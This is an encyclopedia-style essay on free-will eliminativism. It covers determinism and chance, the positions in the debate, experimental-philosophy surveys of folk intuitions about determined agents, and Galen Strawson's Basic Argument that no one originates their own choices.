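# Eliminativism about free will, and whether determined or partly random decisions can be one's own

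## The question, the positions and three senses of "one's own"

Free will is the control people ordinarily think they have over their own choices. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what such control would consist in and whether human beings could have it in the kind of world the sciences describe. Most now tie it to moral responsibility. The usual definition, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adopts, is the kind and degree of control people need over their decisions to be blameworthy or praiseworthy for them. Eliminativists about free will think the ordinary idea is so mistaken that nothing fits it, and that we should give it up.

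The difficulty shows up in ordinary decisions. Nahmias, in *Your Brain as the Source of Free Will Worth Wanting*, imagines someone who has to choose between two job offers, A and B, by five in the afternoon. Both have attractions and drawbacks, and the person cannot turn both down. Suppose this person, Nora, thinks about the pay, the work and the people, and accepts B at ten to five.

Suppose that everything that happens follows, by laws of nature, from what happened before. Then the state of the world a century before Nora's birth already settled that she would accept B. She deliberated, but the outcome seems to have been fixed before she existed. Suppose instead that nothing settled it in advance. Then she might have accepted A with the same reasons, mood and brain, right up to the last instant. Nothing about Nora made the difference, because everything about her was the same either way,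 and the decision starts to look like something that happened to her.

The consequence argument supports the half of the dilemma about determined decisions. Nobody can change the remote past or the laws of nature, so nobody can change what follows from them. The luck objection supports the other half, since if a choice was undetermined, which way it went was luck and not the agent's doing. Many philosophers reject one or the other, but eliminativists typically accept both.

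### Determinism, chance, noise and chaos

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) defines it more strictly, as the thesis that the laws of nature and a complete description of the world at one moment logically imply every fact about every other moment.

The word "complete" matters because a decision can depend on things far away. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, Mary looks up at night, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a little longer. The light that caught her eye entered the solar system only about a day earlier, so the state of the solar system a month ago did not fix her decision. A state from that time that did fix it would have to include everything within a light-month. If determinism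 is true, the world at large fixes a decision. Mary's liking for stars is one small part of that world, and by itself it looks more like her reason for staying than a threat to her freedom.

Determinism does not imply fatalism, the belief that certain things will happen whatever anyone does. If Nora took B because she compared the salaries, her comparing them was among the causes, and without it she might well have chosen differently. Determinism is also different from the claim that every event has a cause. A cause can make its effect likely without guaranteeing it, so an undetermined decision can still have causes, including the person's own reasons. Some older arguments against incompatibilism went wrong by treating "undetermined" as if it meant "uncaused".

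Indeterminism is the view that determinism is false and some events have more than one physically possible outcome. Chance here means that an event really has more than one possible outcome, not that we are ignorant of its causes. Noise is variation in a system's behaviour that its input does not explain, and it may or may not involve chance. For example, a nerve cell is noisy if it gets the same stimulus twice and fires four times on one occasion and six on the next, but the cell may simply have been in a slightly different state the second time.

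A chaotic system can look random even though it is deterministic. On an idealised billiard table with no friction and a round obstacle in the middle, the ball's starting position and direction fix its whole path. But every bounce off the obstacle magnifies small differences, so after several bounces two shots that began almost identically follow very different paths. If we divide the table into quarters and write down every thirty seconds which quarter the ball is in, the list will look random. It will stop looking random if we instead use two-centimetre squares and check ten times a second. A record may therefore look random because it is coarse, even when the process behind it is determined. Similarly, a tossed coin lands the same way each time when experimenters control the starting conditions precisely enough and keep out interference.

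Near-total predictability doesn't imply determinism either. A world could run like clockwork except that, once in a thousand years, a particle appears from nowhere. Determinism would be false there, but almost everything would be predictable.

Philosophers disagree about whether observation could ever separate the two. Patrick Suppes argued that for some processes a deterministic and an indeterministic description fit equally well, however many observations one makes. John Winnie disputed the philosophical conclusions Suppes drew, and the billiard table suggests why, since a closer look sometimes does reveal the mechanism. Either way, variability alone is poor evidence of chance, in brain recordings as well as in billiards.

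Most physicists think quantum mechanics has put an end to strict determinism, although deterministic interpretations survive. Ted Honderich, who defends determinism, replies that it would still hold where it matters, at the level of choices and of ordinary electrochemical activity in the brain. Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025), in *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, think the evidence goes against determinism at that scale as well. They also object to what they call "determinism-plus-randomness", the picture of a mostly clockwork brain that receives an occasional random jolt. On their account, the present state of a creature like us always leaves its future open, and what needs explaining is how the creature gets any control over which future comes about. This does not dissolve the dilemma, but it means that nearly all the difficulty lies in the second half, which concerns randomness.

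### The positions

Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume thought the opposite of freedom was constraint, not causation, and many compatibilists up to the mid-twentieth century also thought free will needed determinism. More recent compatibilists, such as Harry Frankfurt, Gary Watson and John Martin Fischer, have mostly tried to say which causes leave a decision the agent's own.

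Incompatibilists hold that free will cannot exist if determinism is true, which leaves open whether we have any. Those who say we do are called libertarians (the name has nothing to do with politics), and they disagree about how free choices come about. Robert Kane thinks a person's reasons cause a free choice without guaranteeing it. Timothy O'Connor thinks the person is a cause in addition to the events inside her, a view called agent causation. Carl Ginet thinks a free choice needs no cause.

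Hard determinists accept both incompatibilism and determinism, and conclude that nobody has free will. Baron d'Holbach wrote a classic defense of the view in 1770, when Newton's physics still seemed to support determinism. Hard determinism has few defenders today.

Its main successor is hard incompatibilism, the view that, whether or not determinism is true, we lack the free will that basic desert requires. Derk Pereboom is its best-known defender. He grants that agent causation would give us the necessary control if it existed, but he thinks it does not fit with our best physical theories. Galen Strawson goes further and argues that ultimate responsibility is impossible in any world.

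Eliminativism and revisionism answer the somewhat different question of what to do with the idea of free will after finding a mistake in it. As Caruso explains in *Free Will Eliminativism* (2015), eliminativists hold that people have deeply mistaken beliefs about free will and that it therefore does not exist. He counts Pereboom and Strawson among them. Revisionists hold that free will does exist but people have been wrong about what it is like, so they want to correct the idea and keep it. Manuel Vargas has worked out this position most fully, and a review of *Bound* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Shaun Nichols as a revisionist too. An eliminativist and a revisionist could in principle agree on every fact about the brain and physics and still disagree about whether free will exists.

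| Position | Can a decision be free if earlier causes fixed it? | Can it be free if it was partly random? |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | Yes, given the right kind of causes | Usually yes, if the agent keeps control |
| Libertarianism | No | Yes, if the chance comes in at the right place |
| Hard determinism | No | Beside the point: our decisions are not random |
| Hard incompatibilism | Not in the sense basic desert requires | Not in that sense either, unless agent causation exists |
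| Revisionism | Usually yes, on the corrected idea | Usually yes, on the corrected idea |
| Eliminativism | No, as people ordinarily mean "free" | No, as people ordinarily mean "free" |

The revisionist row includes "usually" because revisionists do not all correct the idea in the same way. Eliminativists are a minority among professional philosophers. In the 2020 survey results on PhilPapers' *Free will* page, 59% of 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19% libertarianism and 11% no free will.

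### What makes a decision one's own

When people say that a choice was up to someone, they may mean that she could have chosen otherwise or that she was its source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) treats both as traditional elements of free will. Calling a decision one's own mainly concerns its source, and in that sense the phrase has at least three meanings.

One sense is expression, in which a decision is Nora's own if it comes from what she cares about. Frankfurt located what a person cares about in the desires she wants to be moved by, and Watson in what she judges to be good. Someone who takes a drug out of a craving she wishes she did not have is acting on a desire of hers, but in a fairly clear sense that desire does not express what she cares about.

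Control depends on how the decision came about and what would have changed it. Nora's control, for example, depends partly on whether she would have noticed if A had offered twice the money, and whether that could have moved her. Fischer and his co-author Mark Ravizza set two conditions. The process that produces the decision must let the agent recognise reasons, including moral ones. There must also be at least one possible situation, with the same laws and the same process at work, in which the agent has a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. The encyclopedia's contrasting case is Luke, who does not control whether he stays in because his fear of open spaces is so strong that no reason would get him outdoors.

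Ultimate origin is a much stronger condition, which requires that no complete source of the decision lie outside the agent. If determinism is true, nobody meets it, because a complete source of every decision lies in the world before the agent's birth. Chance removes that outside source, but it is much less clear that chance makes the agent the source instead.

A decision can easily be one's own in some of these senses but not others. In a deterministic world, Nora can take B because she values the work, and be someone who would have switched for a good enough reason. She then has expression and control but lacks ultimate origin. Luke might come to love his life indoors, and staying in would then express him even though he still could not help it.

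Many disputes about free will depend on which of these senses people mean. A compatibilist who calls Nora's determined decision her own is normally talking about expression or control, while Strawson, who denies that it is her own, is talking about ultimate origin. They could agree on every fact about Nora, but their dispute would still not be merely verbal, because they would have to settle which kind of authorship she needs in order to deserve anything.

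The meaning of "deserve" also causes trouble here. Pereboom uses "basic desert" for deserving blame or praise just because one did the act and understood its moral status, apart from any good that the blame or praise does. Caruso and Stephen Morris suggest a way to isolate it, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018). They imagine an all-knowing judge dealing with people after death, when punishment can no longer deter or reform anyone. If it would still be right for the judge to treat a wrongdoer even slightly worse than other people, only basic desert could make it right.

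People who deny basic desert can still hold that an act reveals what someone is like, and that it is fair to ask her why she did it and to expect an apology. Bruce Waller, who rejects moral responsibility in the desert sense, thinks people can nevertheless take charge of their own lives and value doing so. Defenders of determinism have also sometimes meant a weaker kind of responsibility. Hobbes justified punishment partly by its power to deter and reform. Punishment justified that way is not hard to reconcile with determinism, but basic desert is much harder.

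### Epicurus and Chrysippus

Both halves of the dilemma date back to antiquity. Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BCE, believed that everything, including the mind, consists of atoms moving through empty space. He feared that if each motion followed from earlier ones, people would be slaves to fate. According to later writers, he therefore added the swerve, a tiny sideways shift that an atom makes at no fixed place or time. The Roman poet Lucretius gives the fullest account of how the swerve relates to freedom. He pointed to racehorses, which surge forward slightly after the starting gate opens because the mind must first stir the body into motion.

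Lucretius did not explain how a random swerve of atoms helps a horse, or a person, to act freely, and scholars still disagree about what Epicurus had in mind. He may only have wanted to keep the future open, without using swerves to explain particular actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* gives an example that would suit Nora. After thinking it over, a man is about to phone and accept a job when a series of swerves occurs in his mind, and he bursts into Queen's "We Are the Champions". His singing is undetermined, but that does not seem to make it any freer.

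Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens later in the third century BCE, started from the opposite premise. He held that fate, an unbroken sequence of causes, brings about every event, but argued that our actions are still up to us when they come about through us. He compared this to a stone cylinder on a slope, which needs a push to start but rolls because of its own shape. Similarly, an insult may provoke a man, but whether he hits back depends on his character and on whether his reason assents to the thought that hitting back would be good. This is authorship as expression, with some control, since reason can refuse its assent. It does not make us the ultimate origin of our actions, and Chrysippus did not claim that it did.

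Alexander of Aphrodisias, an Aristotelian who wrote some four centuries later, used the comparison against the Stoics. A round object on a slope has to roll once somebody pushes it, so if people are like that, bad people also do wrong by a kind of internal necessity. This objection assumes that praise and blame require the ability to do otherwise, and the Stoics had an argument against that assumption. A thoroughly good person is incapable of acting badly, they said, and it would be absurd to refuse her praise for that reason.

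## Two universes: experiments on what people take free will to be

Eliminativists say that the ordinary idea of free will is deeply mistaken, and this is partly a claim about what ordinary people think. For a long time philosophers made such claims without surveying anyone. Kane wrote that most people start out as "natural incompatibilists" and that philosophers have to talk them out of it. Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, thought that when people hold somebody responsible, it makes no difference to them whether he could have done otherwise. In the 2000s a few philosophers began testing such claims with short stories and questionnaires, a method called experimental philosophy.

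### The supercomputer and the bank robber

In *Surveying Freedom*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005) asked students whether free will is compatible with determinism by describing a determined world without using the word "determinism". They avoided the word because, when they asked students what it meant, some answered "the lack of free will" and many others thought it meant being resolute.

In one experiment, students read a story in which people build a computer that can work out exactly what will happen from the laws of nature and the present state of everything. In 2150 it calculates that Jeremy Hall, who will be born twenty years later, will rob a bank at six in the evening on 26 January 2195. He does. Most of the students thought such a computer was impossible, so the researchers told them to suppose that it existed. Sixteen out of 21 (76%) then said that Jeremy robbed the bank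 of his own free will.

In other versions, 68% said he freely saved a child from a burning building, and 79% said he freely went jogging. In separate groups, 83% judged him blameworthy for the robbery and 88% judged him praiseworthy for the rescue. All the participants were Florida State University students who had never taken a college philosophy course, and only about twenty answered each question.

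The researchers worried that students had noticed the prediction more than the causes behind it, so they wrote a story about identical twins in a world where genes and upbringing completely cause people's beliefs and values. Fred grows up in a selfish family and Barney in a kind one. When each finds a wallet with $1,000 in it, Fred keeps the money and Barney returns it. Again 76% said that both acted of their own free will, though only 60% blamed Fred. *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (2006), by Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, added a story about a universe that repeatedly restarts from the same conditions, in which a woman named Jill steals the same necklace every time. Of the participants, 66% said she decided freely and 77% held her responsible.

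Nahmias and colleagues concluded from this only that incompatibilists can't assume ordinary opinion supports them, and that any theory requiring more of the world than ordinary opinion does needs some other argument in its favour. They did not claim to have shown that people without philosophical training are natural compatibilists, meaning that they think free will can exist in a determined world.

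### Universe A and Universe B

Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, got the opposite result with a different story. In their Universe A, past events completely cause whatever happens next, from the very beginning. Given the past, John had to decide to have French fries at lunch. Universe B is the same except for human decisions. Mary also decides to have fries, but she could have chosen something else given exactly the same past. Over 90% of the participants, undergraduates at the University of Utah, said Universe B was more like ours.

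Some participants were then asked whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for anything, and 86% said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and wants to be with his secretary. Before leaving on a business trip, he sets up a device that burns down his house with his wife and three children inside. Of this group, 72% said Bill was fully morally responsible.

To check whether the students who read about Bill had lost track of which universe he lived in, Nichols and Knobe tried a one-sentence version in which he stabs his family. Still, 50% said that he could be fully responsible. The groups were small here too. The published statistics work out to 10 of 20 students for the stabbing, against 3 of 21 for the abstract question.

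Nichols and Knobe attributed the difference to emotion. They proposed that people hold an incompatibilist theory and apply it when they think calmly, but that horror at a murder stops them from applying it. To test this, they compared two specific crimes, one much more upsetting than the other. When the story took place in Universe A, 64% said that a man who rapes a stranger could be fully responsible, and only 23% said so of a man who cheats on his taxes. In Universe B the figures were 95% and 89%. The more upsetting crime therefore made a large difference only in the deterministic universe.

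This is good evidence that emotion affects the answers, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong. Nichols and Knobe lean towards calling the judgement that Bill is responsible a performance error, like a slip in arithmetic made under stress. They also describe the possibility that feelings such as anger are part of how people competently judge responsibility, which would make the less emotional answer the less reliable one. P. F. Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, had defended a related view in 1962. When Nichols and Knobe explained the conflict to 19 students and asked them to resolve it, ten kept the abstract judgement and nine kept the judgement that Bill was responsible.

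Emotion can't be the whole explanation, because 15 of 19 students said that Jeremy went jogging of his own free will, and jogging doesn't make people angry. Nichols and Knobe point out that the supercomputer story stresses prediction, which many philosophers find less threatening to free will than causes that make a decision inevitable. They may well be right, in which case the way a story presents determinism matters as well as how upsetting the story is.

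### Idle wishes and smuggled chance

Both sides later argued that the other side's participants had misunderstood the stories. Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, think people assume that in Universe A, what you believe and want makes no difference to what you do. They call this bypassing, because the causes seem to go around the person's mind. Determinism doesn't imply it, since even in a determined world Nora's reasons for taking job B are among the causes of her taking it.

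In their two studies, most participants denied freedom and responsibility only when they had made this mistake. The vast majority of those who understood determinism thought it compatible with free will. Compatibilists also think that a person whose wishes have no effect is not free, so answers based on bypassing are not evidence against compatibilism.

Nadelhoffer, Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2020) have a matching explanation for why some people call Jeremy free. They argue that these participants mistakenly read indeterminism into the story, an error known as intrusion. An early hint of this came in 2005, when 14 of 21 students said that Jeremy could have chosen not to rob the bank. Some may have meant only that he would have refrained if he had wanted to, which is consistent with determinism. Intrusion is the stronger belief that he had some chance of refraining even with the same past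 and laws. Someone who believes that is thinking of an undetermined robber, so their calling him free is no evidence for compatibilism.

Adam Feltz and Melissa Millan also suspected that apparent compatibilists might grant free will no matter what, since many people grant it even in stories where fate fixes the outcome whatever anyone does. Andow and Cova (2016), in *Why compatibilist intuitions are not mistaken*, replied that such answers can be coherent. Someone who thinks freedom depends on where an act comes from, not on whether the agent could have done otherwise, can call a fated act free as long as it comes from the agent.

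### How many people misunderstand

Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis, in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, looked for these mistakes in both of the classic stories. Participants recruited and paid online read about either the two universes or the supercomputer, then rated four statements designed to detect bypassing, intrusion or fatalism. One intrusion statement was that people's decisions in Universe A could have been different even if everything leading up to them had been exactly the same. The results include only participants who passed the simple comprehension check that earlier studies relied on.

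Most participants still got determinism wrong, but the two stories encouraged different mistakes. Going by people's average ratings, 91% of those who read about Universe A accepted bypassing, compared with 43% of those who read about the supercomputer. Intrusion was more common with the supercomputer, at 71% compared with 57% for Universe A. Universe A, which is known for drawing incompatibilist answers, thus encourages the mistake that makes people deny freedom, while the supercomputer story, known for compatibilist answers, encourages the one that makes them grant it.

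People who accepted intrusion also granted much more free will. The correlation was 0.81 for Universe A and 0.61 for the supercomputer, where 1 is a perfect correlation. We can't determine from these correlations whether people called the agent free because they thought he could have done otherwise, or were already sure he was free and inferred that he must have had a chance of doing otherwise.

In *Do People Understand Determinism?*, Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer then tested each participant for all three mistakes, using seven stories from earlier research. Of 556 participants, 69% accepted bypassing, 82% fatalism and 55% intrusion. Only 16 people avoided all three, while 190 (34%) made all of them. Many of the answers also seem to contradict each other, since 202 people (36%) accepted both bypassing and intrusion. That amounts to saying that it was not up to John whether he ate fries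 and that it was open to him not to eat them.

The mistakes went along with very different judgements. The table below gives the average agreement that people in the story can have free will and can be morally responsible, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement), with 4 as neutral. It does not account for fatalism, which had no clear effect.

| Mistakes people made | Free will | Moral responsibility |
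|---|---|---|
| Neither bypassing nor intrusion | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Bypassing only | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Intrusion only | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Both | 5.3 | 5.4 |

The first row only partly supports Murray and Nahmias. People who made neither mistake mostly thought that determined agents can be responsible, but their ratings for free will were close to neutral on average. Among people who had not accepted bypassing, those who accepted intrusion rated free will about a point higher but responsibility hardly any higher. Among people who had accepted bypassing, those who also accepted intrusion rated free will about 2.6 points higher and responsibility about 1.8 points higher. The difference was larger for free will in both groups, which may mean that people connect an open future with the words "free will" more than with blame and praise.

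The bypassing figures may be too high, however, because an incompatibilist who understood determinism perfectly well could agree with both statements used to measure bypassing: that it makes no sense to say that Jeremy made his own choice, and that it was not up to him whether to rob the bank. The second is close to the conclusion of the consequence argument. Murray and colleagues reply that in their earlier study people who agreed with these statements also tended to agree that Jeremy's wants and beliefs had no effect on what he did. That helps, but it doesn't show that everyone who agreed meant this, and some of the people in the second row may be consistent incompatibilists. The intrusion figure is more trustworthy, because one of its two statements explicitly holds the past and the laws fixed and still gives Jeremy a chance of choosing differently, which is false of a determined world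 on anyone's view.

### Repeating the surveys, here and abroad

The supercomputer result has held up well, but the Universe A result has not. In the first of these two newer studies, 76% said that Jeremy acted freely and 80% blamed him, almost the same as in 2005. Of 292 people asked about Universe A, 50% said that someone there could have free will, 42% said not, and 58% said that someone there could be blameworthy. In the second study, 51% thought responsibility was possible in Universe A, compared with 14% in the original. Fewer people also believed that our world is like Universe B, 51% and 60% in the two studies instead of over 90%.

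These were not exact repeats. Nichols and Knobe asked students in Utah a yes-or-no question about being "fully" responsible. The later researchers dropped "fully", used a seven-point scale, and surveyed adults online. Someone could easily think that a determined person can be responsible, but not fully. So the 86% may have been right for that question and that group, but it is a poor basis for saying that people in general are natural incompatibilists.

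Earlier evidence from other countries had seemed to support Nichols and Knobe. Sarkissian, Chatterjee and colleagues (2010) asked participants in the United States, Hong Kong, India and Colombia the abstract question, and in all four places a majority denied that responsibility is compatible with determinism.

Hannikainen and colleagues (2019), in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, ran a much larger survey, with 5,268 people in twenty countries and sixteen languages. They asked about a particular wrongdoer, and people tended to hold him responsible even when he was not the ultimate source of his act or had no alternative. American, European and Middle Eastern participants judged him freer and more blameworthy when he was the ultimate source, but this made little difference to Asian participants. In all regions, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking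 were more likely to see a conflict between free will and determinism. Both surveys fit Nichols and Knobe's finding that people tend to give incompatibilist answers to abstract questions and compatibilist answers about particular wrongdoers. The result on reflective thinking also gives some support to the view that the less emotional, incompatibilist answer is the more considered one.

### Knobe's reply

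Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, thinks many researchers are mistaken to take the strange answers as a sign that they need better stories. Suppose some people say in a survey about abortion that the fetus's soul goes straight to hell. A researcher may be certain that this is false, but it would be wrong to keep rewording the questions until nobody said it, because those people believe it. Likewise, if people say that nobody's wishes would matter in a determined universe, the survey has shown that they have a very extreme view of determinism.

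Knobe's best evidence is a comparison with computers. People say that in a determined universe a person's actions would not depend on her beliefs and values, but a computer's output would still depend on its data and code. If they had misunderstood "completely caused", they should have made the same mistake about the computer. They also think that someone in such a universe could crave ice cream and give in, but could not crave it and resist. Knobe concludes that people think determinism would disrupt human agency in particular, and calls this view an extreme form of incompatibilism.

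The comparison makes it unlikely that bypassing is just careless reading. A compatibilist can still reply that this incompatibilism rests on a false belief about how minds work, since in a determined world a person's values would be among the causes of her actions, just as code is among the causes of a computer's output. Someone who gave up that belief after an explanation might give up the incompatibilism too.

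Replying to Knobe in the comments under the post, Samuel Murray objected that the same people also say the agent had a chance of doing something else. He argued that an extreme view ought at least to be consistent, and that these people seem not to know what they are talking about, as one would expect if nobody acquires a concept of determinism outside a philosophy class. Knobe replied that people really do have conflicting intuitions. He thought philosophers start out with the same conflict but, unlike other people, are bothered enough by it to spend decades on it. Murray accepted that contradictory answers alone can't prove that people lack a concept, and neither had a test to settle the matter.

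### A confused concept, two concepts or poor questions

Poor questions explain some of these results. Small differences in wording and in who was asked may account for much of the drop in incompatibilist answers about Universe A. But poor questions can't easily explain the mistakes about determinism, which were common with all seven stories. The stories variously presented determinism as perfect prediction, unbroken causation, exact repetition, or the effect of genes and environment, and it is hard to think of another plain way to describe it.

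Andrew Latham (2026) has proposed that people have a single, conditional concept of free will, whose requirements depend on what our world is like. If human choices turn out to be undetermined, free will requires that they be undetermined, but if they turn out to be determined, determined people can have free will. Peter van Inwagen, who gave the consequence argument its best-known form, has similarly said that if he became convinced of determinism, he would become a compatibilist and not a sceptic.

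If people's concept of free will is conditional, they should give different answers about our own world and an imaginary one, as Roskies and Nichols found in 2008. People who read that scientists believed every decision in our world to be determined agreed fairly strongly that blame was still appropriate, with an average of 5.4 out of 7. When the story was about another universe, the average was 3.7. But when Murray and colleagues used the same two stories, with 85 and 88 people in the two groups, the gap on moral responsibility was only 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. Latham's proposal explains how someone could give both kinds of answer without contradiction, but not why so many people accept statements that contradict the story they have just read.

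Knobe's two intuitions and Murray's suggestion that people have never formed a view about determinism would both explain the contradictions, but Murray's suggestion seems to explain the mistakes better. A person with two clear intuitions should be able to say what a determined world is like and then feel torn about whether anyone in it is free. Over half of Murray's participants misunderstood the determined world itself, leaving the agent a chance that the story had ruled out.

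These results don't show that people lack an idea of free will. In an earlier study by Nichols, both children and adults were more likely to say that a pot of water had to boil, given everything that came before, than that a girl had to steal a candy bar. People seem to believe that their choices are open in a way that boiling water is not. Eliminativists need the stronger claim that this openness is part of what people mean by free will. The best evidence for that claim is that people who accepted intrusion gave much higher ratings for free will. Their ratings for responsibility were also higher, but by less.

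On the other side, Monroe and Malle (2010) asked people to say in their own words what free will is, and the answers did not assume indeterminism or uncaused choices. If people believe their choices are open, but openness isn't part of what they mean by "free", learning that determinism is true would correct that belief, and they could still call each other's choices free for much the same reasons. Even if openness is part of the meaning, a partly mistaken idea of free will may still refer to something real.

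## The cake and the collecting tin: Galen Strawson's argument that no one originates their choices

Galen Strawson's argument against free will is about where a choice comes from, whereas most of the surveys asked whether the choice could have gone differently. If the argument succeeds, nobody is the ultimate origin of any decision, even if the future is open.

Strawson's best-known example is about a cake. You go to a shop on the evening of a national holiday, meaning to spend your last ten pounds on one. The shop is closing and has one cake left, which costs ten pounds. On the steps someone is shaking a collecting tin for Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity. You can give the money away, buy the cake or walk off. In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Strawson (1994) says it seems completely clear to you that what you do next is up to you, and that you will be responsible for it. You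 can't avoid choosing, because walking off would also be a choice.

Strawson thinks that situations like this are the source of our belief in free will. He also thinks the belief is false, and that you can work this out without doing any science.

### The Basic Argument

Strawson argues against what he calls true or ultimate moral responsibility, which he explains with the story of heaven and hell. If people have this kind of responsibility, it at least makes sense to say that it could be just to torment some of them for ever and reward others with everlasting bliss. Someone can believe in it without believing in an afterlife, as many atheists have. Strawson's *The Bounds of Freedom* (2002) also defines ultimate responsibility without the story, much as Pereboom defines basic desert.

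The argument covers things people do deliberately and for reasons. Applied to the cake, it goes like this:

1. You give the money away, or keep it, because of how you are mentally: what you want, what you believe and what you care about.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what you do, you must be ultimately responsible for how you are, at least in the mental respects that led you to do it.
3. To be ultimately responsible for how you are, you must have consciously chosen to be that way, and your choice must have succeeded.
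4. You could make that choice only if you already had some preferences or values to choose by.
5. To be ultimately responsible for the choice, you must be ultimately responsible for those earlier values, so you must have chosen them as well.
6. That earlier choice needed still earlier values, and so on without end. The series would need a starting point at which you originated yourself, and there can't be one.
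7. So you are not ultimately responsible for what you do, and neither is anyone else.

Step 3 requires more than causing your own character. Someone whose years of heavy drinking have made him irritable has caused his irritability, but he never chose it. In *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, an interview with Tamler Sommers (2003), Strawson describes a case that comes closer. A lazy person who wants to love exercise can force himself to do it every day until, with luck, he does love it. But he started because he already wanted to love exercise, and he didn't choose that want. Perhaps he had an earlier want to have it, but then we can ask where that one came from, and eventually we reach wants he simply had. So Strawson agrees that people can change themselves, but denies that they can do it from a starting point they also made.

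Strawson concludes that, ultimately, punishing people for their actions is exactly as just as punishing them for the natural colour of their hair. But he accepts that punishment may be useful, even indispensable, and that millions of people are thoroughly responsible in a weaker, everyday sense.

### Determinism and chance

None of the steps depends on determinism. Your character might make you likely, but not certain, to give the money away, and you would still be acting because of how you are.

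Chance doesn't stop the regress either. Suppose a random event in your brain when you were six made you more generous. You didn't choose that event any more than you chose your genes, so it can't make you responsible for being generous. Suppose chance also affects your decision on the steps of the shop, so that the way you are doesn't fully explain why you put the money in the tin. Strawson would say that the rest of the explanation is chance, and you aren't responsible for that either.

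The argument therefore does not assume determinism, but it does assume that an undetermined event can never add to an agent's responsibility. Strawson thinks this is obvious. Kane disagrees. He accepts that people must in some sense make themselves, and tries to end the regress with undetermined choices by which people form their own characters.

### Why nothing can cause itself

To escape the regress, you would have to be the cause of yourself, or *causa sui*, in at least some mental respects. Strawson likes to quote Nietzsche, who compared wanting to be one's own cause to trying to pull oneself out of a swamp by the hair, as Baron Münchhausen does in German tall tales.

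On Strawson's Basic Argument, even someone who had always existed could not be responsible for how they are. Robert Hartman, who rejects the argument, explains why in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (2018). However long the series of choices is, responsibility has to enter it with some particular act, and that act would have to make you responsible for how you are. But on Strawson's rule you can't be responsible for the act unless you are already responsible for how you are. The idea of such an act is therefore contradictory, and Strawson concludes that not even God could be responsible in this way.

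Strawson thinks ultimate responsibility is a contradiction, but that the idea still has a meaning and people can believe in it. He compares it with a round square. We can say what a round square would be: a figure with four equal straight sides and four equal angles, with every point on its edge the same distance from the centre. We know that there can't be one because we understand the description. He thinks people can believe in ultimate responsibility because hardly any of them have thought about what it would require.

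### Why the feeling survives the argument

Suppose you stand outside the shop, convinced that determinism is true. You believe that in five minutes you will be able to look back and say that earlier causes had already settled what you did. Strawson thinks this belief won't weaken your feeling that the choice is up to you now. He thinks the feeling is just as strong in someone who accepts the Basic Argument, which implies that chance wouldn't make the choice up to you either. This suggests that the feeling doesn't come from secretly doubting determinism or hoping that it is false.

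Strawson concludes that the feeling doesn't depend on any theory about where your character came from. You are fully aware of your options, you know you can choose, and you believe one option is morally better. That awareness seems enough to make you completely responsible. Strawson thinks it can't be, because which reason you finally act on still depends on the way you are.

Strawson admits he can't live by his own conclusion. He told Sommers that when he thinks he has done something bad, he feels wholly responsible for it. He once wrote that he regards the good he does as pure good fortune but admires other people's good actions as if they deserved the credit. He thinks a few people may lose the feeling of radical freedom after years of spiritual discipline. Asked whether it would be good to lose it at the press of a button, he said it might be blissful but might also take you out of the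 range of normal human relations.

The feeling survives the argument, but that doesn't count for much on either side, since many illusions persist after people know about them. The feeling may not be about ultimate origin at all. Outside the shop, you are aware that you can give the money or keep it, and you probably aren't thinking about where your values came from. A compatibilist can say that you feel control, which you really have, and that the idea of having made yourself comes in only when a philosopher asks about it.

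### Responsibility without a responsible past

Most critics attack the claim that you must be responsible for how you are in order to be responsible for what you do. Fischer points out that nobody controls everything an action depends on. You couldn't have given the money away if a meteorite had destroyed the earth that morning, and you had no control over whether one did. It would be absurd to conclude that you can't be responsible for giving it.

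Michael Istvan, who defends Strawson, replies that the argument requires only that you be responsible for the part of your mind that explains the act, not that you control everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports his view that you can hardly be responsible for an act if nothing that contributed to it was up to you. Even this weaker requirement leads to a regress, because if at least one contributing factor must be up to you, then at least one factor behind that one must have been up to you too, and so on. So Fischer's meteorite shows that total control is too much to require, but it doesn't refute Strawson.

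Randolph Clarke and Alfred Mele question even the weaker requirement. Mele notes that many theories of free action try to explain how an act can be up to someone when her mental make-up is not. C. A. Campbell defended an old theory of this kind, which separates the self from the character. On this theory, your character inclines you towards the cake, but your self considers the inclination and can decide against it. Strawson asks why the self decides as it does. If it decides because of what it is like, you would have to be responsible for what it is like, and the regress starts again. If the decision is partly due to chance, the self isn't responsible for the chance.

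This is a good answer to Campbell, but it assumes that responsibility must always come from something earlier for which you were also responsible. Hartman thinks it can come by degrees. When a child first becomes able to recognise moral reasons and act on them, she is slightly responsible for what she does. Her actions help form her character, so she becomes slightly responsible for that too, which makes her more responsible for what she does next. Eventually she is fully responsible, although she began with abilities she had simply been given.

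Strawson answers such proposals by looking at the first attempt at self-improvement. The child made that attempt, in the way she did, because of genes, surroundings or chance. Strawson (1998) argues in *Luck Swallows Everything* that if she tried harder than other children, she was lucky to have the kind of character that makes such an effort. Neil Levy adds that "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck", since later attempts also depend on luck, for example on her mood or on which considerations occur to her.

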